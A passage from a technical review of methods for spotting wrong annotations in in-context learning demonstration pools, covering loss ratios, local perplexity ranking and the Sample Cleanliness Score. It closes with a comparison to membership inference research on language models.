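Liang and colleagues give no argument for dividing rather than subtracting, and other work does not always distinguish the two. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) describes PMI as one log-likelihood divided by another, but its formula subtracts them. The term "instruction-following difficulty" is also used for both versions. It originally meant the ratio of losses, but *Boosting LLM via Learning from Data Iteratively and Selectively* (2024) uses it for a ratio of perplexities, whose logarithm is a difference between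 losses. The two answers in the table have perplexity ratios of 0.02 and 0.30, which puts the first answer ahead.

### What the answer is compared with

Both corrections need a probability for the answer on its own, which is hard to measure. Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates of P(y) varied wildly, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained on whole documents and few documents open with "whirlpool bath". They therefore kept a short piece of the prompt that shows what kind of text to expect, such as "because" for COPA or "? the answer is:" for CommonsenseQA. *Dual-objective Language Models* similarly uses "Answer:". The choice of words may matter, since Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that the original GPT-3 paper, which used "Answer:" or "A:", reported improvements on only 5 of 17 datasets.

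Liang and colleagues use no prefix. The drop from L(y) to L(y|x) then includes any reduction in loss that comes from the cue that a short answer follows, which any question would provide. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 6.0 with no prefix, 4.0 after "Answer:" and still 4.0 after the full question. With "Answer:" as the baseline, the ratio is 1.0, which correctly shows that the question contributed nothing. With no prefix, it is 0.67, as if the question had helped. This would not affect the ranking if the cue lowered every answer's loss by the same proportion, but a template for short answers probably helps a name or a number more than a full sentence.

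*Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) uses a fuller baseline with two prompts, one with ordinary demonstrations and one with the same answers but empty queries. The second prompt shows the model what answers in this dataset look like without any information about the question. The score is again the difference in the answer's log-probability between the two prompts. The method adapts an earlier one that required training twice, with and without the inputs.

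*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) used that earlier method on CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, and found that some of the lowest-scoring sentences had wrong labels. For example, "Cynthia chewed." was labelled ungrammatical and scored −3.5 bits, which means that label was about 11 times less probable when the model saw the sentence than when it did not. This supports the general idea of comparing an answer's probability with and without its query. But CoLA has only two labels, and the models had trained on them, so the baseline was much easier to estimate than it is for free text.

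### Wrong answers and hard questions

A high ratio is not always a sign of an error. *From Quantity to Quality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the same ratio, L(y|x)/L(y), to choose examples for training a model to follow instructions. Li, Zhang and colleagues preferred examples with high ratios because they reasoned that a model can already follow the instructions in low-ratio examples and has little left to learn from them. Of these high-ratio examples, they discarded only those with a ratio above 1, where the instruction made the answer less expected.

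They trained a 7-billion-parameter model briefly on about 1,000 varied examples, then used it to score the 52,002 examples in Alpaca, a set of instructions with machine-written answers. A model trained on about the top 5% beat the official Alpaca model, which was trained on all 52,002. In a comparison on 100 instructions, human raters preferred the new model 49 times and the official one 26 times. Training on the examples with the lowest ratios gave the worst results of the selection methods they tried.

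If high ratios mostly marked wrong answers, selecting for them should have produced a worse model. It did not, so many of these examples were presumably sound but difficult. Filtering out high ratios from a pool of demonstrations would remove these examples too. This might matter less in a prompt than in training, because a demonstration in a prompt mainly shows the task.

A cut-off at 1 would keep most of them. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), which selects training examples for writing Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, recommends this cut-off because it follows from the definition and needs no tuning. But it is too lenient for finding wrong annotations, because a plausible wrong answer also becomes more expected after the query. "Barney Stinson is the mother" is far likelier after a question about the sitcom than at the start of a document, so its ratio would almost certainly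 be below 1. Even an unrelated answer can have a ratio below 1 when the baseline has no prefix. The ratio is therefore more useful for ranking answers than for accepting or rejecting them one at a time.

### Popular wrong options

Familiarity could also mislead a model that reads a list of options and replies with a letter, even though no answer text is scored. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12,210 questions in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, using Wikipedia page views to measure each option's popularity. Page views are a reasonable stand-in for the familiarity that L(y) measures. Across 22 models, page views had an average correlation of 0.70 with the average log-probability of a name's tokens without any context.

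GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers to each question, and the researchers used them to build several versions of the test. In the harshest version, all three wrong options were more popular than the right one. Abdallah and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on 874 multi-step questions in this version, with demonstrations added to the prompt.

| Demonstrations | Accuracy (%) | Choices among the two most popular options (%) | Sum |
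|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.5 | 51.7 | 97.2 |
| 5 | 46.5 | 52.8 | 99.3 |
| 10 | 47.5 | 54.8 | 102.3 |

They conclude that demonstrations barely help and may reinforce the preference for popular options, perhaps because the demonstrations themselves contain popular names. The first claim is plausible, but the second is doubtful. The third column shows how often the model chose one of the two most popular options out of four. The right answer is always the least popular option in this version, so no choice can count towards both accuracy and this measure, and the two figures cannot add up to more than 100%. With ten demonstrations they do, so at least one of them must be wrong. Without demonstrations, only 2.8% of choices fell outside both columns, so the two figures combined could rise by at most 2.8 points, but the reported rise is 5.1.

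The evidence for this preference is mixed. When Llama-3-8B made a mistake without demonstrations, it chose one of the two most popular options about 95% of the time, compared with the 67% expected if mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options. It had also answered 336 of the questions correctly in its own words, but picked the right option for only 61% of these when the wrong options were popular. Yet its overall accuracy was no lower with popular wrong options (45.5%) than with randomly chosen ones (44.9%). Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some famous names are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. Popular wrong options did lower the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, from 62.8% to 55.4%.

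Their own correction lowers the probability of each option according to its page views and raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 45.5% to 67.0%. This test favors any such method because the right answer is always the least popular option, so a rule that chose that option without using the question would score 100%. Dividing by L(y) carries a similar risk in a pool of annotations, where the noise procedure determines how familiar the wrong answers are. The division will look more effective if the wrong answers are mostly common phrases than if they are mostly obscure names.

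### One answer per question

PMI and the test of popular options both involve choosing between answers to one question, and the intrinsic-corrected loss suits the same kind of comparison. If a pool recorded both "Tracy McConnell" and "Barney Stinson is the mother" for the sitcom question, the answer with the lower ratio would be the better candidate. The wording of the question would affect both ratios.

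A pool with one annotation per query has no such pair, so a filter still has to compare ratios across different questions. Liang and colleagues found that the ratios of right and wrong annotations were well separated among Natural Questions entries on a single topic, such as people or places. This is their only evidence for the division on its own, but their plot of raw losses mixed all topics together, so part of the improvement over raw loss may come from comparing entries within one topic.

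## Differences between subject areas, and ranking against similar examples

A ratio of 0.6 between L(y|x) and L(y) can belong to a correct answer in one subject area and a wrong answer in another. Liang and colleagues found cases of this in Natural Questions. They had GPT-4 sort the training questions into topics, including locations, people, dates, music bands, numbers and sports teams. They computed the ratio for correct and wrong annotations with two small models, Gemma-2b and GPT-Neo-2.7B, and plotted the ratios for four pairs of topics.

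| Scoring model | Topics | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | Locations and people | Similar distributions |
| Gemma-2b | Dates and sports teams | Correct dates have clearly higher ratios than correct teams and overlap with wrong teams |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | Dates and people | Similar distributions |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | Music bands and numbers | A mismatch like that between dates and teams |

One sentence in the paper assigns the last comparison to Gemma-2b, but the figure's caption and an earlier sentence both give GPT-Neo-2.7B.

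The ratio still worked well within each topic, so the problem comes from using one cut-off for both dates and teams. Suppose the ratios run from 0.2 to 0.4 for correct teams, 0.5 to 0.7 for both wrong teams and correct dates, and 0.8 to 1.0 for wrong dates. A cut-off of 0.45 sorts the teams perfectly but discards every date question. Raising it to 0.75 keeps the correct dates but also keeps all the wrong teams. Separate cut-offs of 0.45 for teams and 0.75 for dates would sort both topics without mistakes.

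The ratio is still informative in this example. If the four groups are equally large, a randomly chosen correct entry has a lower ratio than a randomly chosen wrong one about 87.5% of the time, because only the comparison of correct dates with wrong teams is left to chance. But the errors all fall on one topic. Filtering at 0.45 would remove every date question from the pool, so TopK would have to select demonstrations about other topics for a new date question.

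It is unclear how often this happens. Six topics make 15 possible pairs for each model, and Liang and colleagues show two, without giving numbers for the gaps. The cause is also less certain than the name "extrinsic bias" suggests. They attribute the gaps to the model's uneven knowledge, but most of their topics describe a kind of answer rather than a field of knowledge. A question about when a team won a title could count as a date question even though it is about sport. The word "when" makes a date likely, but the day, month and year can each still be hard to predict, so the loss may fall less than it would for a team's name. Comparing dates in sport with dates in biology would help separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of the answer's form.

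### Judging an example by its neighbours

Gao and colleagues had already recognised that perplexity also depends on the subject of a question. They point out that a mathematical question with a correct answer can have a higher perplexity than an everyday question with a wrong one. In Gao and colleagues' slides, the explanation takes the form of a sum:

perplexity = inherent perplexity + matching perplexity

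Inherent perplexity reflects how familiar the model is with the question and its correct answer. Matching perplexity is the amount a wrong answer adds. If a question has a perplexity of 20 with its correct answer and 31 with the wrong answer recorded for it, the inherent part is 20 and the matching part is 11. Gao and colleagues call this split conceptual rather than mathematical. Calculating the two parts for an entry in a real pool requires knowing the correct answer.

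Inherent perplexity is similar to extrinsic bias, but it applies to a single entry and includes the effect of the question's wording, while extrinsic bias is an average over a subject area. The sum also does not remove intrinsic bias, since a familiar wrong answer could lower the perplexity to 17 and make the matching part −3.

Local perplexity ranking assumes that similar questions have similar inherent perplexity. If that holds, an entry with a much higher perplexity than its neighbours probably has a wrong annotation. The method starts with a candidate demonstration chosen by random selection, TopK or DPP. It then finds the four closest entries in the pool, using embeddings from BERT, an older and much smaller language model, and ranks all five from lowest to highest perplexity. An entry fails if its rank divided by five is at least 0.5. If the candidate fails, the method replaces it with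 the closest neighbour that passes.

Here is an invented cluster in which the candidate asks when the *Titanic* sank.

| Question | Recorded answer | Closeness to the candidate | Perplexity | Rank | Rank ÷ 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was the *Titanic* found? | 1985 | Third | 18 | 1 | 0.2 |
| When did the *Bismarck* sink? | 27 May 1941 | Second | 22 | 2 | 0.4 |
| When did the *Mary Rose* sink? | 1545 | Fourth | 26 | 3 | 0.6 |
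| When did the *Titanic* sink? | the Bee Gees | Candidate | 31 | 4 | 0.8 |
| When did the *Lusitania* sink? | open clusters | First | 34 | 5 | 1.0 |

The candidate fails, and so does its closest neighbour, the *Lusitania* question. The *Bismarck* question is the next closest and passes, so it goes into the prompt. The question about finding the *Titanic* has a lower perplexity, but it is further from the candidate.

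In a cluster of sports questions, correct answers might have perplexities from 9 to 14, and a wrong answer might have a perplexity of 16. Although 16 is lower than any perplexity in the table, the wrong answer would still rank last among the sports questions. By ranking answers only against similar examples, the method corrects for differences between subject areas without estimating them.

The test is strict because only two entries in each cluster can pass. The *Mary Rose* question would fail if it were the candidate, even though its answer is correct. If ranks were random, the method would replace about 60% of candidates even in a pool with no errors. These replacements would do little harm because each is a similar question with a correct answer.

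### Results on noisy pools

Gao and colleagues tested the method on six datasets, mainly with Llama-2-7B. Besides Natural Questions, SciQ and GeoQuery, they used WebQuestions (questions put to Google, with answers from a database), SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) and NL2Bash (instructions to be translated into Linux commands). The table shows TopK's scores without and with local ranking. The scores are for exact matches, except on GeoQuery and NL2Bash, where they are BLEU scores, which count short word sequences shared with the reference answer.

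| Dataset | Clean pool | 60% irrelevant noise | 60% relevant noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 20.25 → 19.19 | 5.90 → 9.64 | 8.50 → 11.98 |
| WebQuestions | 30.16 → 29.24 | 8.00 → 14.54 | 18.88 → 21.28 |
| SQuAD | 56.97 → 57.27 | 29.10 → 41.30 | 41.37 → 48.37 |
| SciQ | 68.62 → 70.06 | 29.31 → 48.06 | 49.47 → 56.32 |
| GeoQuery | 44.17 → 43.32 | 9.96 → 24.39 | 34.90 → 37.74 |
| NL2Bash | 35.71 → 33.92 | 9.95 → 23.47 | 27.48 → 29.49 |

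Ranking improved scores on every noisy pool in the table and lowered them by at most 1.8 points on a clean one. The gains were larger with irrelevant noise, partly because it had lowered scores more, and partly because plausible wrong answers raise perplexity less and are harder to spot. None of the noisy pools recovered fully. SciQ had the largest gain, 18.75 points, but its score was still about 20 points below the clean pool's.

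The paper's text mistakenly says that the score for random selection on Natural Questions rose from 28.21 to 42.00 at 60% irrelevant noise. The results table gives those figures for SciQ. On Natural Questions, the score rose from 4.23 to 8.87.

Part of the SciQ gain came from sorting the demonstrations, not from ranking. After choosing them, the method sorts them so that the ones most similar to the new query come last. Without sorting, TopK scored 41.03 on SciQ instead of 48.06. Sorting made much less difference to TopK on the other five datasets, and ranking alone still improved every TopK score at 60% noise.

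Scores also depended on the number of demonstrations. With 60% irrelevant noise on SciQ, ranking raised TopK's score from 40.54 to 49.88 with two demonstrations, and from 12.87 to 28.10 with eight. Eight ranked demonstrations still did worse than two unranked ones. If each demonstration has a one in five chance of being wrong after ranking, there is a 64% chance that two are both correct and a 17% chance that eight all are.

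The method also improved results with other models. At 60% irrelevant noise, the average score over the six datasets rose from 18.93 to 30.46 with Llama-2-13B and from 19.24 to 27.03 with Mistral-7B.

Gao and colleagues also report improvements in classifying film reviews and news topics, but there they compared each candidate's label with its neighbours' labels instead of using perplexity. Those results support consulting neighbours, but they aren't evidence that perplexity can identify wrong annotations.

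### When most annotations are wrong

Local perplexity ranking assumes that most annotations in the pool are correct, but it can work with fewer. In the best case, every wrong annotation in a cluster has a higher perplexity than every correct one. Two correct annotations out of five are then enough, because only the two with the lowest perplexity can pass. If only one is correct, a wrong one passes with it, so the final demonstration is correct half of the time.

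If 60% of annotations are wrong and the errors fall at random, a cluster has at least two correct entries with probability 0.663 and exactly one with probability 0.259. The chance of a correct demonstration is 0.663 + 0.259/2, or about 0.79, so the method could at best reduce the share of wrong demonstrations from 60% to 21%. The next table gives the same calculation for noisier pools, along with the average gains Gao and colleagues measured for TopK on the four question-answering datasets.

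| Noise ratio | Wrong demonstrations, best case | Gain with irrelevant noise | Gain with relevant noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21% | 10.0 | 4.9 |
| 70% | 35% | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 53% | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 75% | 0.9 | 1.5 |

(The text of the paper gives the first gain as 10.26, while its table implies 10.00.)

In practice, the method falls well short of the best case. At 60% irrelevant noise, TopK with ranking scored about as well on these datasets as TopK without ranking did at 40%. Ranking therefore helped about as much as cutting noise by 20 percentage points, while the best case would cut it by 39. At 80% noise, the best case would still remove about a third of the wrong demonstrations. Judging by how TopK's score falls as noise rises, that should have raised the score by around 10 points, but ranking raised it by 0.8.

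So a shortage of correct neighbours can't be the whole explanation. Another likely reason is that some wrong answers have low perplexity, perhaps because they are familiar phrases. The more wrong entries a cluster has, the more likely one of them is to rank near the top.

Gao and colleagues found that scores improved as they lowered the threshold, especially at 60% noise. This fits the calculation. If only the lowest-ranked entry can pass, one correct entry in five is enough, which raises the best-case chance of a correct demonstration at 60% noise from 79% to 92%. A threshold of 0.75, which lets three entries pass, still gave clear gains over no ranking. Increasing the number of neighbours from two to six made little further difference.

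These experiments scattered the errors at random, but real errors may be less evenly spread. An annotator who misunderstands one subject could get a whole group of similar questions wrong. Some clusters would then have no correct entry to switch to, even if only 10% of the pool were wrong.

### When similar questions are not equally hard

The method also assumes that similar examples are equally hard for the model. Ranking an example against its neighbours reduces the differences between subject areas, but difficulty can still vary within one. For example, "When did the Second World War end?" is close in wording to the same question about an obscure medieval siege, but the first date appears far more often in the model's training data. A wrong answer to the first question could therefore have a lower perplexity than the right answer to the second.

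How neighbours are found can change the results considerably. Gao and colleagues replaced BERT's embeddings with BM25, a search formula that compares texts by their shared words and gives rare words more weight. With TopK and 60% irrelevant noise, this lowered the ranked score on SciQ from 48.06 to 38.90 but raised it on GeoQuery from 24.39 to 32.76. Scores on the other four datasets moved by less than a point. Ranking with BM25 still scored higher than no ranking on all six datasets, so the ranking method doesn't depend on one measure of similarity. Neither measure was reliably better at finding comparable questions.

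They tested the assumption further on three sizes of OPT, a family of models from Meta. The figures are averages at 60% irrelevant noise, and the last column is the gain from ranking as a share of the points lost to the noise.

| Model | Clean pool, no ranking | Noisy pool, no ranking | Noisy pool, with ranking | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 13.06 | 5.95 | 6.41 | 6% |
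| OPT-2.7B | 15.30 | 7.01 | 9.02 | 24% |
| OPT-6.7B | 23.46 | 7.68 | 12.91 | 33% |

The gain shrank from 5.23 points with the largest model to 0.46 with the smallest. Small models had less to regain, but they also recovered a smaller share of it. Their perplexities may be worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, or may vary more between similar questions. Both explanations are more likely than Gao and colleagues' suggestion that a weak model can't measure the distance between examples precisely, so its neighbours aren't really comparable. In their set-up, BERT finds the neighbours whichever OPT model they use. The test can't separate these explanations, and it also changes the model that answers the questions.

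### Local and global ranking

A simpler alternative is to ignore the neighbours and take the entries with the lowest perplexity from a large set. Gao and colleagues compared their local method with this global ranking over sets of about 100 candidates. The table shows average scores with TopK on the four question-answering datasets.

| Pool | No ranking | Local ranking | Global ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
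| Clean | 44.0 | 43.9 | 40.6 |
| 20% irrelevant noise | 37.0 | 41.4 | 39.9 |
| 40% irrelevant noise | 28.3 | 36.0 | 35.9 |
| 60% irrelevant noise | 18.1 | 28.4 | 31.8 |
| 60% relevant noise | 29.6 | 34.5 | 33.9 |

Global ranking outperformed local ranking at 60% irrelevant noise with all three selection rules, averaging 30.17 against 27.86, and was slightly ahead on average at 40%, although the paper concludes that it cannot outperform local ranking. Local ranking did better with relevant noise and on clean pools. It was also much faster, taking 0.57 hours on average against 3.05, because it calculates perplexity only for each candidate and its neighbours.

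The trade-off is probably between correctness and relevance. At 60% noise, a set of 100 has about 40 correct entries, so a handful with the lowest perplexity could all be correct. A cluster of five has two correct entries on average, and often fewer. When the wrong answers have nothing to do with the question, avoiding them matters more than staying close to the new query. A clean pool has no wrong answers to avoid, so choosing the lowest perplexity only steers the prompt towards subjects and wordings that the model already predicts easily.

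## Estimating extrinsic bias with substitute answers

Local perplexity ranking needs correctly annotated neighbours, and a pool with many errors often has too few of them. Liang and colleagues instead compare each recorded answer with answers that are almost certainly wrong. If the recorded answer is right, its intrinsic-corrected loss should be well below the average for the wrong answers, whatever the subject area.

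### The ideal average

In symbols, the extrinsic bias of a demonstration (x, y) is Φ (the Greek letter phi), an average over a region N with radius η and volume V:

Φ(x, y) = (1/V) × ∫ [L(y′|x′) / L(y′)] dV, taken over all (x′, y′) in N

For a question about when the *Titanic* sank, the region might include questions about other shipwrecks, each with a range of possible answers. A corrected loss of 0.60 would be a good sign if the average in the region were 0.90, but unremarkable if the average were also 0.60.

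Nobody can compute this average, because an integral needs a continuous space in which regions have volumes, and texts are separate strings. Liang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the formula refers to a continuous space, but they do not construct one or specify a distance.

Summing over strings instead would also be infeasible. Llama-2-7B, the default model, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 33 trillion three-token answers to a single query. Scoring them all at a thousand answers per second would take roughly a thousand years.

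Even if we could complete the sum, the average would mostly reflect the model's losses on gibberish, because the definition gives every pair the same weight and almost all three-token strings are gibberish. A useful estimate has to depart from the definition and use answers that people actually write.

### The practical version

The procedure for one entry in the pool has four steps:

1. Compute the recorded answer's intrinsic-corrected loss, L(y|x)/L(y).
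2. Take 50 substitute answers from a corpus.
3. Compute L(y′|x)/L(y′) for each substitute y′, leaving the query x as it was.
4. Average the 50 ratios to get Φ, and divide Φ by the recorded answer's ratio.

The result is the Sample Cleanliness Score:

Sample Cleanliness Score = Φ / [L(y|x) / L(y)]

A higher score suggests a correct annotation, so the scale runs opposite to loss. A score of 1 means the recorded answer fits the query no better than the average substitute.

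Here is an invented calculation for "When did the *Titanic* sink?", with five substitutes instead of 50.

| Answer | Loss without the question | Loss with it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the therefore sign" | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.90 |
| "Tracy McConnell" | 6.0 | 5.7 | 0.95 |
| "the Bee Gees" | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.00 |
| "1" | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| "1945" | 4.0 | 3.4 | 0.85 |
| Average of the substitutes (Φ) | | | 0.90 |
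| "1912" (recorded answer) | 4.0 | 2.4 | 0.60 |

The score is 0.90/0.60, or 1.5. Now suppose another entry asks which football club a player joined, and the recorded club is wrong. The question halves the loss on the wrong club's name, but it also halves the average loss on the substitutes, perhaps because many of them are names and the answer should be a name.

| Entry | Intrinsic-corrected loss (lower is better) | Φ | Sample Cleanliness Score (higher is better) |
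|---|---|---|---|
| Correct date | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.5 |
| Wrong club | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |

The corrected loss alone ranks the wrong club ahead of the correct date. Dividing Φ by this loss reverses the ranking, because a fall of one half is not unusual for the football question.

The division works best when a query changes the loss of every answer by the same proportion. That proportion then appears in Φ and in the recorded answer's ratio, so it cancels. The cancellation also helps correct for the missing prefix in L(y). In the earlier example, a wrong answer had a ratio of 0.67 only because the template indicated that a short answer would follow. If the template also gives the substitutes an average ratio of 0.67, the score is 1.0, which correctly shows that the question itself contributed nothing. The cancellation is only partial when a question lowers the loss of some kinds of answer more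 than others, and Φ then depends on which substitutes are in the sample.

Φ does not change how two answers to the same query rank, because both scores have the same numerator. The second correction therefore cannot fix a mistake that the first one makes in ranking them. For the question about fertilising an egg, the invented ratios were 0.40 for the wrong answer, "hundreds of millions", and 0.50 for the right one, "1". With a Φ of 0.80, the scores are 2.0 and 1.6, so the wrong answer still ranks first.

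Liang and colleagues state that a correct entry scores higher than a wrong one even when the two come from different areas, but this is an expectation, and exceptions are easy to construct. For example, a correct but obscure date with a ratio of 0.85 and a Φ of 0.90 scores about 1.06, while a plausible wrong club with a ratio of 0.40 and a Φ of 0.50 scores 1.25. As with the ratio, a fixed cut-off at 1 would miss many plausible wrong answers, so the method fits a statistical mixture model to all the scores in the pool to decide which entries to remove.

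### Where the substitutes come from

Liang and colleagues tried one corpus made up of the pool's own annotations, including the wrong ones, and another made up of annotations from other datasets. Their main results use whichever corpus gave the better score, and their further analyses use the second.

Substitutes drawn from the pool's own annotations resemble the answers being examined and require no other dataset. If the pool contains short names and dates, so will the substitutes. But their mix changes with the noise ratio, so if 80% of the annotations are irrelevant noise, about 80% of the substitutes will be answers to a different task. External answers stay the same at every noise ratio, but they may differ in form from the recorded answers. For example, full sentences would be a poor comparison for a pool of names.

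With either corpus, the substitutes need not be correct answers to their original questions. "Tracy McConnell" is a correct annotation for the sitcom question and "Moreirense F.C." is a wrong one for its own question, but both are wrong answers to the *Titanic* question. Unlike local perplexity ranking, the method therefore has a good chance of working when most annotations are wrong.

#### The length cap

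The method discards any substitute with more than η tokens. Liang and colleagues set η to the length of the recorded answer or of the longest annotation in the pool, whichever is greater. Since the recorded answer is itself in the pool, for every entry η is the length of the longest annotation in the pool. The cap can therefore remove only substitutes from outside the pool. For example, if the longest annotation has 20 tokens, the method drops a 35-token answer from another dataset.

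The paper presents this cap as a limit on edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. Counted in words, the distance from "the Bee Gees" to "open clusters" is 3, for two replacements and one deletion. Edit distance can never exceed the length of the longer string, because it is always enough to replace the words position by position and then add or delete the remainder. Two answers that both satisfy the length cap therefore satisfy the distance limit, and the distance need not be calculated.

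Edit distance ignores meaning, so the limit does not keep substitutes "within a bounded semantic radius" of the original, contrary to what Liang and colleagues say. Counted in words, "1912" is one replacement away from both "1913" and "Barcelona". The limit allows answers on any subject, as long as they are of the permitted length. Anything Φ captures about a subject area therefore comes through the query.

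#### One set of answers for every query

To save computation, Liang and colleagues use the same substitutes for every entry in a dataset. A substitute's loss without a query, L(y′), doesn't depend on the entry, so 50 such calculations are enough for the whole pool. Using new substitutes for each of 10,000 entries would require up to 500,000 calculations.

Sharing the set also makes the scores easier to compare. Suppose the substitutes for one date question were mostly years and those for another were mostly band names. The first question would probably have a lower Φ, since a date question makes years more expected, and its recorded answer would get a lower score by chance. With a shared set, both questions get the same substitutes. An unrepresentative set can still distort the scores, but it affects every entry, and some of the distortion will be common to all of them.

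A shared set also makes Φ depend only on the query, although the definition gives each demonstration its own region, centred on both its query and its answer. Two entries with the same question therefore get the same Φ, even if one answer is a date and the other is a football club.

### The number of calculations

Most of the cost comes from scoring the substitutes after each query. The table shows how many of these calculations the four pools require.

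| Pool | Entries | Losses of substitutes after a query |
|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions | 1,261 | 63,050 |
| SciQ | 6,059 | 302,950 |
| Natural Questions | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| SQuAD | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |

For Natural Questions, the recorded answers add 10,000 losses with their queries and 10,000 without, and the substitutes add 50 without a query. The total is 520,050 losses, about 26 times as many as the intrinsic correction needs alone. Local perplexity ranking would need at most 10,000 perplexities for the same pool, one per entry.

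Each calculation takes fairly little compute because the model processes the query and the answer together and outputs the probabilities of all the answer's tokens in one pass, without generating any text. The scores also don't depend on the user's new question, so a pool needs to be scored only once.

Liang and colleagues report that each experiment took half an hour or less. If that time includes the scoring, Natural Questions required about 280 calculations per second, and SQuAD required more than 550. The SQuAD rate is hard for a model with 7 billion parameters to reach, because every question comes with a passage from Wikipedia. A program can process the question and passage once and reuse the stored results for all 50 substitutes. The paper doesn't mention this shortcut, but either the code used it or the half hour probably leaves out some of the scoring.

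The number of calculations is proportional to both the number of entries and the number of substitutes. Halving the substitutes to 25 would cut the calculations from 500,000 to 250,000. A smaller scoring model also reduces the arithmetic in each calculation. GPT-Neo-1.3B has less than a fifth of the parameters of Llama-2-7B, so it needs roughly a fifth of the arithmetic.

### What the practical version leaves out

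The practical version differs from the definition in more than the number of pairs it averages over.

| | Definition | Practical version |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | All queries in the region | The original query only |
| Answers | All answers in the region | 50 answers from a corpus |
| Weights | Equal for every possible pair | More common answers are more likely to be included |
| Limit on distance | An unspecified measure | A cap on answer length |

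The first row matters most. Suppose a region contains just three questions, all about shipwrecks, with average ratios of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 over the same set of answers. Under the definition, all three have an extrinsic bias of 0.80. The practical version uses each question's own average, so the first question's bias is 0.90. A correct answer to that question with a ratio of 0.60 would score 1.33 under the definition and 1.5 in practice.

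Using more substitutes does not close this gap, because the practical version estimates a different quantity, which is how much one query changes the loss of answers in general. With 5,000 substitutes, Φ for the first question would still estimate 0.90 rather than 0.80, only more precisely.

The practical Φ may be more useful in some respects. If odd wording raises the loss of every answer to a question by a tenth, the practical Φ also rises by a tenth, and the score stays the same. An average over many questions would dilute the effect of the wording. But the practical Φ contains no information about how well the model answers other questions in the area, even though uneven knowledge is the reason Liang and colleagues give for correcting extrinsic bias.

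The neighbours that Gao and colleagues use in local perplexity ranking are closer to the definition in one way, because they are real entries with different queries and answers. In that method, a correct entry should have a perplexity similar to that of its neighbours, most of which are presumably correct too, whereas with substitute answers it should have a much lower corrected loss than the substitutes, which are nearly all wrong.

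### Altered copies in membership inference

Privacy researchers use a similar comparison for a different purpose. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. A simple attack flags texts with a low loss, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to texts they have trained on. But short, simple or repetitive sentences also have a low loss, even if the model has never seen them.

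Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, correct for this with slightly altered copies of the text, which they call neighbours. They subtract the average loss of the copies from the loss of the original:

difference = L(text) − average of L(altered copy)

If the difference is below a chosen threshold, they conclude that the text was in the training data. Suppose a stock phrase has a loss of 1.5 and its copies average 1.6, while an unusual sentence has a loss of 2.8 and its copies average 3.6. The stock phrase looks more like training data when judged by raw loss, but the unusual sentence does when judged by the difference, which is −0.8 for the sentence and −0.1 for the phrase. The ranking reverses much as it did for the date and the football club.

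The copies should be as plausible as the original, so Mattern and colleagues change a single word in each and use BERT to choose the replacement. They leave the original word in place but apply strong dropout to its embedding, which randomly sets many of its numbers to zero, so BERT still has some information about the word's meaning. If they hid the word completely, BERT might replace "great" in "The movie was great" with "bad". They keep the 100 most suitable copies.

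They tested the attack on a small GPT-2 model they had trained further on news summaries, tweets or Wikipedia excerpts. The table shows how often a random training text ranked ahead of a random unseen one; guessing would give 0.5.

| Texts | Raw loss | Loss compared with altered copies |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Tweets | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Wikipedia excerpts | 0.52 | 0.62 |

The attack worked much better with more copies and with copies closer to the original text. On news summaries, Mattern and colleagues set the threshold so that the attack wrongly flagged 1% of the unseen texts. It identified 8.29% of the training texts with 100 copies but only 2.98% with five, which was less than the 3.50% identified using raw loss. When two words were replaced in each of the 100 copies instead of one, it identified 4.09%.

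These figures don't show how many substitutes Φ needs, because the two methods measure different things. An altered copy is meant to be as natural as the original and must stay close to it, so that any remaining gap in loss comes from the model's exposure to the exact text. A substitute answer is meant to be wrong for the query, so that the gap comes from how well the recorded answer fits the query. Replacing "1912" with "Barcelona" would ruin a membership test, but it is an ordinary substitution in the method of Liang and colleagues.

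Membership attacks try to detect memorisation. When a model has memorised a question along with its correct answer, the Sample Cleanliness Score rises, which helps to identify the annotation as correct. But a wrong answer that many web pages repeat alongside the question could also get a high score.

Membership inference has proved much harder on the original training data of large models. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five attacks, including the one with altered copies, in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* They used the Pythia models, which were trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. On samples from the whole collection, the attack with altered copies scored between 0.499 and 0.511 on the same scale as above, about the level of guessing. Code from GitHub was the only exception among the seven types of text they tested, and there the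 attack scored 0.635 to 0.698.

Duan and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the models training on a large amount of text for only about one pass, so a single document has little effect on them. Unseen texts also share many phrases with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in unseen Wikipedia samples also appeared in the training set.

Later tests of attacks that need little compute gave similar results. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared text from before and after a fixed point in Pythia's training, which ensures that both sets come from the same distribution. None of the six attacks it tested ranked training texts significantly better than chance, but it did not test the attack with altered copies. Attacks that use more compute can do better. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*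 (2025) reports successes against pre-trained models with an attack that requires training additional models for comparison.

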